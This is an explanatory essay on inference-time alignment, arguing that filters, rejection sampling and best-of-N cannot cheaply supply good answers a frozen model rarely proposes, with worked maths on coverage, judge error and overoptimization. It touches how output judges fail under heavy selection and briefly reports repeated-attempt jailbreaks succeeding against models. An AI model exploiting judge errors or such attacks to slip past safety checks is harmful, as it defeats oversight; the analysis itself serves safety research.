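# Why a safety constraint at inference cannot supply good behavior the base policy rarely proposes

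## What is a safety constraint at inference, and what is it meant to replace?

A safety constraint at inference is a check on what a language model generates while people are using it. It does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Instead, a separate component accepts, rejects or ranks the model's output, and the user sees only what passes. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights so that the model generates acceptable answers in the first place. Researchers often call the approach without training "inference-time alignment". *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines its aim as improving a given model's behavior with sampled outputs and a reward signal, without updating the model's weights or even having access to them.

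There is a simple argument that safety constraints at inference could not make fine-tuning unnecessary. A filter can only select from the answers the model generates. If the model seldom generates one that is helpful, honest and safe, the filter has to go through a great many answers to find it, and training the model to give such answers more often would take less compute. The strength of this argument depends on some details of how the answers are generated.

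### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens:

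P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Given a prompt, the frozen model assigns a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities are the proposal distribution. The frozen model that generates the answers is the base policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a rule for picking actions.

Suppose a frightened user writes that a newly prescribed medicine has caused dizziness and a racing heart, and asks whether to stop taking it tonight. A good answer has to be accurate, since some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly and some reactions are dangerous to ignore. It also has to be kind, safe, and useful enough to act on before the next dose. It might include a question about which medicine it is, a list of symptoms that call for an ambulance, and a way to reach a pharmacist at night. The base policy gives some probability to answers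 like that, but also to a flat "yes, stop", a page of package-insert prose, a brisk refusal and, if it was trained only to predict text, a forum post by another worried patient.

Any single wording of an answer is unlikely. If every token of a 100-token answer had probability 0.9, the whole answer would have probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The relevant quantity is therefore the total probability of all acceptable wordings, p, which is the probability that one sample from the base policy for this prompt is a good answer.

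### What training does to the distribution

Developers shape the distribution in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, and a model with only this training is called a pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give several reasons to train the model further after supervised fine-tuning. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not keep up with new requirements, and qualities such as safety or tone are hard to capture in one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. A doctor might struggle to write the perfect reply to the frightened user but still see at once which of two drafts is better.

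Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From many of these marks developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption is that annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards then mean a coin flip, and a gap of 2 means that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model π to

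maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

A cost model is the same kind of network as a reward model, but it is trained on judgments of harm to predict how harmful an answer is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes the pairing of reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, a training method that raises reward while capping expected cost. Two scores are better than one because the same sentence can raise both. For example, a precise dose may be both the most useful and the most dangerous part of an answer.

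### The forms a constraint can take

Reward models and cost models can evaluate a language model's output as separate models, without being used to train it. Systems that use them this way differ mainly in when they evaluate the output and what they do next.

The simplest constraint is an output classifier, which labels each finished answer acceptable or unacceptable. When it rejects one, the user gets a refusal fallback, a fixed safe reply such as a suggestion to see a doctor. In rejection sampling, the system draws answers one after another until the judge accepts one. (Xiao and Zhu use the term differently, for picking a model's best outputs to fine-tune on.) Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, even when all N are poor.

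Token-level steering intervenes while the answer is still incomplete. At each step, the system scores the partial answer with each candidate next token added, then adds that score to the token's log-probability, so tokens the judge scores higher are more likely to be sampled. Finally, a planner searches over sequences of actions and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The most ambitious version is "objective-driven AI", in which a planner uses a learned model of the world to find actions that meet a goal within fixed guardrails. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants such systems to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" (*Objective-Driven AI*, 2024). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses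 a new approach to AI* (2026).

### Why people would rather not fine-tune

Much of the case for constraining a model at inference is about money and access. Retraining is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat it for each application, user population and change in safety requirements. It also requires large sets of preference data and access to the model's parameters, which many leading models do not offer (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*). A hospital that rents a model through an interface may be unable to change its weights, but it can still sample eight answers and choose one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds that RLHF risks overfitting and that its reinforcement learning stage is often hard to stabilize.

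Constraints are also easy to swap. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, count this among the main practical advantages, since adapting to a new task takes only a new reward objective. If the hospital decides after an incident that no answer may recommend a dose, its engineers can change the judge that afternoon. Fine-tuning for the same result would require new data, another training run, and some assurance that nothing else in the model's behavior had changed.

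Another kind of constraint is a safety budget, which limits the expected safety cost. Ji and colleagues look for the policy that does the task best while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d, chosen by the operator. Chittepu and colleagues set a similar limit, τ, and turn it into a single score, r − λc, where c is the cost model's output and λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Raising λ never raises the expected cost, so a simple search over a small set of calibration prompts can find a value that meets the limit. A fine-tuned model also trades helpfulness against harm, but that trade-off is spread through its weights, where nobody can read it directly.

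How well an explicit budget limits harm depends on how it is defined, though. Chittepu and colleagues cap the average harm, so a very harmful answer can still fit within the budget if enough other answers are harmless. Ji and colleagues aim for a stricter goal, which is to stay within budget with a probability approaching one. Both measure harm with a cost function, and if that function underrates the danger of stopping a heart medicine overnight, the budget will not reflect the full danger.

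LeCun has a different objection to fine-tuning. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he argues that training on expert answers becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, because no training set covers the long tail of uncommon ones. The frightened user, with an unusual drug and an unusual reaction, may well be in that tail. This is a fair point against demonstrations, but it does not obviously favor a learned judge, whose own training set also leaves a long tail of cases uncovered.

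A safety constraint at inference avoids retraining the base policy, but the savings are easy to overstate. Someone still has to train the reward and cost models, usually on the same sort of preference data that RLHF needs. The fine-tuning it avoids is also modest by the standards of the field. Xiao and Zhu put a typical instruction set at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer, compared with billions or trillions of tokens for pretraining. And a system that draws many answers and shows one has to generate all of them for every query.

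### The argument

That recurring bill is what the argument against relying on constraints alone is about. It has four premises.

1. A safety constraint at inference only selects among the answers that the base policy proposes.
2. For some prompts that matter, good answers are rare in the base policy.
3. Finding a rare answer by selection costs too much.
4. Fine-tuning makes good answers common, so that each later answer is cheap.

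Therefore fine-tuning is still needed.

People who build inference-time methods accept much of this. Hsu and colleagues write that such alignment is effective only if the base policy has sufficient coverage of high-reward answers, and they describe a line of work that fine-tunes models to improve that coverage. Coverage here means how much probability the base policy gives to the answers that a better policy would give. They measure it by averaging, over the better policy's answers, the ratio of the better policy's probability for an answer to the base policy's. A large ratio means poor coverage. If the better policy is the base policy with everything but the good answers removed, the ratio is exactly 1/p, or 1,000 when p is one in a thousand. Some theoretical work avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu,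 2026) starts from a base policy that is already "fairly good", which premise 2 denies for the hard prompts.

The claim that a constraint only selects among the base policy's answers can also be stated mathematically. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats an inference-time method as a function that turns the base policy into a new distribution, from which answers are then sampled. In Hsu and colleagues' formulation, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a weight that grows with its score. An answer with zero probability under the base policy therefore still has zero probability, however large its weight.

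But a large enough weight can make rare answers common. If p is 0.001 and every good answer gets a thousand times the weight of every other answer, good answers make up about half of the new distribution. In theory, then, premise 1 rules out almost nothing. In practice, a system can't draw from the new distribution directly. It reweights a batch of samples from the old one, and if the batch contains no good answer, reweighting can't produce one. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, the claim about compute.

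The argument concerns good answers that are rare rather than impossible. A language model's last layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer is possible unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do. Let p be the probability that the model gives a good answer to a particular prompt in one attempt. If p is one in a thousand, getting a good answer takes a thousand attempts on average, and whether that is too many depends on who pays for the computation and what is at stake. If p is one in a trillion, it is zero for practical purposes. Because p varies by prompt, a model may answer nine in ten medical questions well on the first attempt and still have a tiny p for a frightened user's question.

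A good answer has to do more than avoid forbidden content. "I cannot give medical advice" breaks no rule. An output classifier will pass it and a cost model will probably score it as harmless, but a user who asked whether to take the next pill still does not know. Ji and colleagues similarly object that trained safety classifiers assess only whether a response is safe, not whether it serves the task. An operator who only wants to block forbidden text can do so easily with a reliable classifier and a refusal fallback, however bad the base policy is. The argument here applies instead to anyone who wants the constraint to deliver good answers.

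Each premise could be false. Premise 1, that the constraint only selects, does not hold in the same way for a system that borrows proposals from another model, or for a planner that can find good actions no trained policy proposes. We would need to test Premise 2 by measuring how rare good behavior is in an untuned model and whether a prompt alone can make it common. Premise 4 depends on what fine-tuning changes. There is some reason to doubt it, because the RLHF objective penalizes moving away from the old model and its optimum has the same reweighted form, so training may run into the same limit.

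Premise 3 could fail in more ways than the others. It depends on how many samples it takes to get a rare answer, what happens when the judge makes mistakes, and whether checking partial answers avoids the need for so many samples. Experiments that compare frozen models steered by a cost model with fine-tuned models test the premise more directly. The number of samples comes first because, with a perfect judge, it depends only on p.

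## How many samples does it take to find a good answer the model rarely gives?

A judge that never makes a mistake is the best case for a safety constraint at inference, so we start there. Real judges do make mistakes, and their mistakes do the most harm when good answers are rare. With a perfect judge, the number of samples needed to find a good answer depends only on how often the base policy proposes one.

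### What a filter does to the proposal distribution

Let a(y) be the probability that the base policy gives answer y to some prompt, and let b(y) be 1 if the judge accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. A system that draws answers until the judge accepts one will return y with probability

g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all the answers that the judge accepts. This is ordinary conditioning: g is the base policy's distribution, given that the answer is acceptable. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that of all the distributions that never break the rule, g is the closest to the base policy, as measured by the KL divergence.

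Like any reweighting, the filter cannot make an answer possible if the base policy gives it zero probability. It raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, 1/Z, so the relative odds of any two accepted answers do not change.

This is a problem for rules that only forbid. Suppose the base policy gives the frightened user dangerous advice 49.9% of the time, a brisk refusal 30% of the time, package-insert prose 20% of the time and a good answer 0.1% of the time. A judge that rejects only the dangerous advice accepts 50.1% of answers, so everything it accepts becomes about twice as common. Refusals rise to about 60%, package-insert prose to about 40%, and good answers to about 0.2%. There are still 300 refusals for every good answer.

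A stricter judge could also reject the refusals and the answers that read like a package insert. It would then accept one answer in a thousand, so the system would have to keep sampling until it drew an acceptable one.

### The price of one good answer

If the judge accepts only good answers, Z equals p. Let m be the average number of draws. The system always draws once, and with probability 1 − p it rejects the answer and starts over. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. Filtering therefore makes good answers 1/p times as common and takes 1/p draws on average.

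For the frightened user, with p = 0.001, that means 1,000 draws on average. At 500 tokens an answer, the system generates half a million tokens to send one reply. All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 draws, that chance is only 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about 3/p draws, which here is 3,000 draws, or 1.5 million tokens.

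The chance of at least one good answer changes with N and p as follows:

| Draws (N) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.3% |

Drawing the answers in parallel takes less time but the same amount of compute. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, likewise measure compute by the number of answers a method draws and scores.

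When p is around 0.1, sampling can be inexpensive. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on real software bugs, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. Five attempts from this model fixed more bugs than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. The models are old, but the comparison shows that premise 3, that finding a rare answer by selection costs too much, is false when good answers are only moderately rare and inexpensive to check.

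Kim and colleagues measured how many samples it takes when good answers are rarer. They had Gemma-2B, a small pretrained model, write 30 tokens of free text, and accepted the text only if it contained the word "amazing". A string search is a nearly perfect check for this, so the number of samples needed depended only on how rarely the model used the word. The acceptance rate was 0.0023, or one text in 435. In a second task, GPT-2 had to continue a story with a gloomy opening so that it ended very happily, and one continuation in 200 passed. Kim and colleagues then trained the models toward the distribution of accepted texts, which raised the acceptance rates to 0.416 and 0.306, so that an acceptable text took two or three samples on average.

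A better way of choosing among the draws would not have helped, because it cannot find a good answer in a batch that has none. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Suppose a better policy gives some answers up to M times as often as the base policy does. In some cases, any method that draws whole answers and scores them then needs roughly M draws to do nearly as well, even with a flawless reward model.

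### How far best-of-N can move the model

Rejection sampling keeps drawing until it succeeds, whereas best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance, which limits how much it can help. Best-of-N can return an answer from a given set, such as the good answers, only if at least one of the N draws belongs to that set. The chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single draw, so best-of-N makes any set of answers at most N times as likely as it was. The exact formula in *BOND* (2024) leads to the same bound, because it multiplies an answer's old probability by a sum of N terms, none of them larger than 1. A hospital that samples eight answers can raise the frightened user's chance of a good one from 0.1% to at most 0.8%.

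The bound doesn't depend on how the judge assigns scores, so it also limits the damage a bad judge can do. Some safety proposals rely on this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's idea of a "quantilizer". Instead of taking the action with the highest score, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution, so a disastrous action that happens to score well stays rare if it was rare to begin with. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that works the same way, by picking at random among the highest-scoring draws. The same limit applies to good answers, so a rare answer that would help the frightened user stays rare too.

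The KL divergence, which RLHF penalizes during training, also measures how far best-of-N can move the model. Each possible answer has a percentile u by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If ties are rare, a single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N draws has density N · u^(N−1) at percentile u, so the very best answers become N times as likely, and this factor falls quickly below the top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the answers that the system returns, which equals log N − (N − 1)/N.

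The divergence would be log N if every returned answer had become N times as likely. The subtracted term, which is close to 1 when N is large, accounts for returned answers that rank near the top but not at it, which gain less than that. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 5.9 for N = 1,000, and doubling N adds less than 0.7.

Researchers had often treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound:

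KL(best-of-N ‖ base policy) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The true divergence can be far lower. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N gets. In another worked example, a model's three best answers have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Extra draws achieve very little until the next better answer starts to appear among the samples, so the divergence levels off and then rises again at around 1,000 draws and around 100,000.

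Beirami and colleagues show that rejection sampling with a perfect judge produces a policy whose divergence from the base policy is exactly log(1/p), where p is the probability that the base policy gives a good answer. When p is 0.001, the divergence is 6.9. A filtered policy at divergence D therefore needs e^D draws per answer on average, which is about 1,100 draws at a divergence of 7 and 1.2 million at 14. They consider a small divergence desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its existing capabilities. But if the base policy rarely gives good answers, a policy with a small divergence from it will also rarely give them.

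This is easy to miss in published results, which often give a win rate, meaning how often the judge prefers the chosen answer to a single answer from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-N is at most N/(N + 1), and close to that when ties are rare. Because the best of eight poor answers usually beats a ninth, a developer could truthfully report that best-of-8 beats the base policy in nearly nine comparisons out of ten, even though the frightened user gets a good answer less than 1% of the time.

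### Requirements and steps multiply

A good answer can have a probability as low as one in a thousand even when none of the qualities it needs is very rare. Suppose one in ten answers to the frightened user is accurate, one in ten of the accurate ones is also kind, and one in ten of those is specific enough to act on before the next dose. Then p is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand.

Each rate here applies only to the answers that met the earlier requirements, because multiplying the rates among all answers is correct only if the requirements are independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits for the general case of a chain of stages that must all succeed. The chain's chance of success is never higher than that of its least reliable stage, and it can be much lower. If 10% of answers are accurate, 10% are kind and 10% are specific, p could be as high as 10%, because the same answers might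 be all three. It could also be close to zero if the requirements conflict, as usefulness and safety do when the user wants an exact dose.

There is some evidence that combining requirements makes success rarer in practice. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten language models on writing tasks with up to ten simultaneous instructions and on programming tasks with up to six, and performance fell consistently as the number of instructions rose. The instructions concerned text and code rather than safety, so the result shows only the general pattern.

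An agent that has to take many actions in a row needs far more samples. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that if each of k steps fails independently with probability ε, and one failure ruins the attempt, the whole attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. If the base policy has a 0.2 chance of a good action at each of ten steps, that probability is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If every step takes 500 tokens and every attempt runs to the end, one success takes about 50 billion tokens on average.

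The result depends heavily on the chance of success at each step. Doubling it to 0.4 makes a successful attempt 1,024 times as likely, and at 0.9 about one attempt in three succeeds. The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that the system judges only whole attempts. Checking each step as it happens would greatly change the number of samples needed. But the calculation also assumes that failed attempts are harmless, which is true of an unseen draft but not of an email the agent has already sent.

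### Why an average over prompts is a poor guide

The discussion so far covers a single prompt, but developers usually report an average over many prompts, and p can differ enormously between them. To get the average success rate after N draws, compute 1 − (1 − p)^N for each prompt and then average the results, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does for a perfect judge. Averaging p first and putting that average into the formula can give a much higher rate.

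Suppose p is 0.9 for 900 of 1,000 medical questions and one in a million for the other 100. Eight draws per question would leave about one question in ten without a good answer, and 1,000 draws would barely reduce that. The average p is 0.81, and if every question had that p, eight draws would leave only about one in 600,000 without a good answer. The average also understates how many draws are needed. Drawing until every question had a good answer would take about 100,000 draws per question on average, nearly all of them spent on the hard tenth, compared with 1.2 if every question had a p of 0.81.

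Real models show the same pattern. When Brown and colleagues gave Gemma-2B a set of competitive programming problems, single attempts succeeded 0.02% of the time. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the model solved 7.1% of the problems, but it would have solved about 86% if they had all been equally hard. The Pythia models, an older family that Brown and colleagues suspect was trained on less code, solved none of the problems with 10,000 attempts per problem.

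*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why extra samples help much less than the formula for one prompt suggests. It uses data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and from several leading models of the time on 159 harmful requests, where "success" meant that an attacker's repeated attempts got the model to comply. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over prompts, that chance fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had an extremely small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

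The share of unsolved prompts falls more slowly when more prompts have a success probability p near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), then the unsolved share shrinks like N^(−b) for a large number of draws N. A small b means that many prompts are crowded near zero. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many draws when b = 1 and about ten times as many when b = 0.3. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had no such crowd of hard prompts. It complied with every harmful request within the attackers' budget, so the attacks' average success rate rose faster than this law predicts.

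These very small probabilities are also hard to measure. If a developer draws 1,000 answers to a prompt and finds no good one, p could be one in 2,000 or one in a trillion. Several thousand more samples would probably turn up a good answer in the first case, but no feasible number would in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the values of p they can measure and extend it toward zero. This predicts the average over a set of prompts fairly well, but it doesn't identify which unsolved prompts are hopeless.

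### How often the user gets the fallback

No operator will draw a million answers to one question, so a real system stops after N draws and sends the refusal fallback if the judge has rejected them all. With a judge that accepts only good answers, the probability of a refusal is (1 − p)^N. The frightened user would get a refusal 99.2% of the time with eight draws, 37% with 1,000 and 5% with 3,000.

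With a perfect judge, the fallback makes the system safe even if p is zero, because every reply is either an answer the judge has correctly accepted or a fixed text that people have checked in advance. But this doesn't guarantee that the reply is helpful, and the smaller p is, the more often the user gets the fixed text.

A low fallback rate doesn't prove helpfulness either. The lenient judge described earlier, which rejects only dangerous advice, would reject all eight draws only 0.4% of the time. An operator who watched only the fallback rate would much prefer it to the strict judge, but users would get a good answer 0.2% of the time with the lenient judge and 0.8% with the strict one. The lenient judge's other users would mostly get refusals and package-insert prose from the base policy itself.

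The fallback, a message with a night pharmacist's number and a list of symptoms that call for an ambulance, might still be the most useful thing the frightened user reads that evening. But people wrote it, and it is the same for every drug and every reaction. If the user will get it 99 times out of 100, the hospital could send it immediately and skip the eight draws.

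## What goes wrong when the judge makes mistakes and good answers are rare?

Suppose the hospital's judge is accurate but not perfect: it accepts 95% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. How far anyone can trust an answer it accepts depends on how many of the candidates were good to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are good is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

where t is the probability that the judge accepts a good answer and f is the probability that it accepts a bad one.

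When p = 0.3, 1,000 samples contain about 300 good answers, of which the judge accepts 285, and 700 bad ones, of which it accepts 7, so about 98% of accepted answers are good. For the frightened user, p is 0.001. Out of 100,000 samples, the same judge accepts 95 of the 100 good answers and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones, so only about 9% of accepted answers are good.

To get back to 95%, the judge could accept only 5 of those 99,900 bad answers, or about 1 in 20,000, while still accepting 95 of the good ones. To be 95% confident that a judge accepts bad answers this rarely, the hospital would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 60,000 bad answers and find no mistakes.

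Raising the judge's acceptance threshold lowers f, but it usually lowers t as well. A judge's ROC curve plots this trade-off. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this curve and the base policy's coverage determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best policy.

### More draws let more mistakes through

With a perfect judge, extra draws could only help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for an imperfect one. Let s be the probability that the judge accepts a single sample, whether good or bad. If the system draws N answers independently and returns one of the accepted ones at random, the user gets a good answer with probability

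(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are good, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. More draws raise only the second factor, so the success rate can never exceed the first. For the frightened user, the formula gives these results:

| Draws (N) | Good answer | Bad answer | Refusal fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7% | 7.7% | 92% |
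| 100 | 5.8% | 61% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 91% | under 0.01% |

With 1,000 draws, a perfect judge would deliver a good answer 63% of the time, but this judge does so less than 9% of the time. The extra draws mostly replace a harmless fallback with a bad answer.

Some of those bad answers are only unhelpful, but the base policy gives this user dangerous advice 49.9% of the time. If the judge's mistakes fall evenly on all kinds of bad answer, the user gets dangerous advice about 4% of the time with 8 draws and 46% of the time with 1,000, which is hardly better than having no judge. With 8 draws, nearly all of the safety comes from the fallback. A judge that catches dangerous answers more reliably than unhelpful ones would do better, but dangerous advice would still become more common with more draws.

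Requiring two such judges to accept each answer would let through 1 bad answer in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, and about 90% of accepted answers would then be good. But the same plausible mistake tends to fool several judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can even make accepted answers less reliable, if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

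A vote among the candidates has a more basic problem, because it returns the most common answer and so will almost never return a rare one, however good it is. Given enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98% of a set of mathematics problems correctly at least once, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

### The limit set by coverage and judge error

Best-of-N has no acceptance threshold, so it needs a different analysis. Huang and colleagues consider a reward model that gives an answer the score r̂(y), when its true quality is r*(y). They measure the judge's error by its mean square over samples from the base policy a:

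ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²], with y drawn from a

They measure coverage as before, by the average ratio of a better policy g to the base policy:

C = E[g(y) / a(y)], with y drawn from g

When g is the base policy restricted to good answers, C is 1/p, or 1,000 for the frightened user.

The regret of a method is the expected true quality of g's answers minus that of the answers the method returns. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that samples from the base policy and scores the results, there is a case in which

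regret ≥ ¼ √(C · ε²)

This is a worst-case result for C of at least 16. Some judges with typical error ε may do better, but more compute cannot remove the limit. The limit is 2.5 times ε at C = 100 and about 8 times ε at C = 1,000.

A judge's average error over the base policy's samples gives very little weight to rare answers. Suppose good answers have a true quality of 1 and all others 0, and the base policy produces a good answer with probability p = 0.001. A judge that scores every answer 0 is wrong only about the good ones, so its mean squared error is 0.001. A developer who saw that number might think the judge was excellent, but no method could use its scores to find a good answer.

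In later work, *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses this limit as the benchmark for methods that also protect the privacy of the reward model's training data. Hosseini and colleagues replace numerical scores with a model of which answer in a pair people prefer, but their best possible guarantee still worsens in proportion to the judge's error times a measure of coverage.

### Why best-of-N improves and then gets worse

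For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove a bound with two terms. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most about

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as g's. The second term rises because best-of-N can make some answers up to N times as likely, and those may be the ones the judge overrates. The mean squared error over the returned answers can then be N times as large as over ordinary samples, which gives a root mean squared error of √N · ε.

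This is overoptimization, in which selecting harder for a high score eventually lowers true quality. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N's regret grows this way, so the rising term is not just a weakness of the proof. The best N depends on C and ε, which an operator seldom knows for a particular prompt.

When answers are either good or bad, the bound is better. The first term becomes e^(−pN), which is nearly the chance that a batch contains no good answer, and best-of-N is close to optimal if N is chosen well. But the judge's mistakes still do more harm when good answers are rare. Reducing the first term to 5% takes about 3/p draws, which makes the second term about 5.5ε when p is 0.1 and 55ε when p is 0.001.

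### Being pessimistic about high scores

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how much a high score can count. It has a setting, β, that controls how cautious it is, and it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them all.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over those answers is 1.
3. Use that expression as each answer's weight. Answers below the cutoff get zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.
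4. Go through a batch of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If there is none, return one more ordinary sample.

For example, suppose one answer in ten scores 1, the rest score 0.5, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.45. Each high-scoring answer gets a weight of 5.5 and each of the others gets 0.5, so the method returns a high-scoring answer 55% of the time. Best-of-N would return one whenever the batch contained one.

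This caution stops the decline. For a fixed β, the method's guarantee holds for any sufficiently large N, so an operator can add draws without losing it. With the best β, the regret matches the worst-case limit up to a constant factor, which best-of-N cannot always do. But choosing that β again requires knowing C and ε.

The method still depends on coverage because it penalizes policies that favor answers the base policy rarely gives. If only one answer in a thousand in the example scored 1, the method with the same β would raise that answer's probability from 0.1% to just 0.6%. Returning it every time would require a β of 0.0005 or less. The method would then accept about one draw in a thousand, so it would again need about 1/p draws. It would also lose its protection against a rare bad answer mistakenly scored 1, because it relies only on the score to tell good answers from bad ones.

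Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 8,192 draws per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the base policy, for two base policies and four reward models:

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
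| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the smallest and weakest judge, best-of-N with thousands of draws did worse than taking the first answer. Pessimism prevented that, but with the strongest judge it reduced Mistral-7B's improvement by about ten percentage points. On a problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so pessimism was unnecessary there.

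With the weak judges, the comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but held best-of-N at 8,192 draws. The comparison also mainly tests judge error. Correct answers to grade-school problems are probably not very rare for these models, so the results provide little evidence about a prompt like the frightened user's.

### A defense of best-of-N

Sriraman and Block argue that this theory makes best-of-N look worse than it is because it uses the wrong measures of performance and judge error. People usually compare answers rather than score them, so nobody observes a true numerical quality. Squared error also changes if a developer doubles all of a judge's scores, although best-of-N would still pick the same answers. Sriraman and Block therefore measure performance by win rate against the base policy, and the judge's error by how often it misorders two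 samples from that policy.

By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor, while InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. This fits the GSM8K results, where best-of-N did as well or better with good judges.

The two papers' results on overoptimization agree, though. Sriraman and Block's bound for best-of-N also has a term that grows with N, roughly N times the judge's pairwise error. Their own variant, which picks at random from the top 1/M of draws by score, replaces N in that term with M. Extra draws then do no harm, but someone still has to choose M.

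The change of measure does not help much when good answers are rare. Matching the base policy restricted to good answers requires M to be about 1/p, which makes the error term the pairwise error divided by p. For the frightened user, the guarantee is useless unless the judge misorders far fewer than one pair in a thousand. A judge that makes more mistakes than that might still do well in practice if it only misordered pairs of bad answers, but the theory does not guarantee it.

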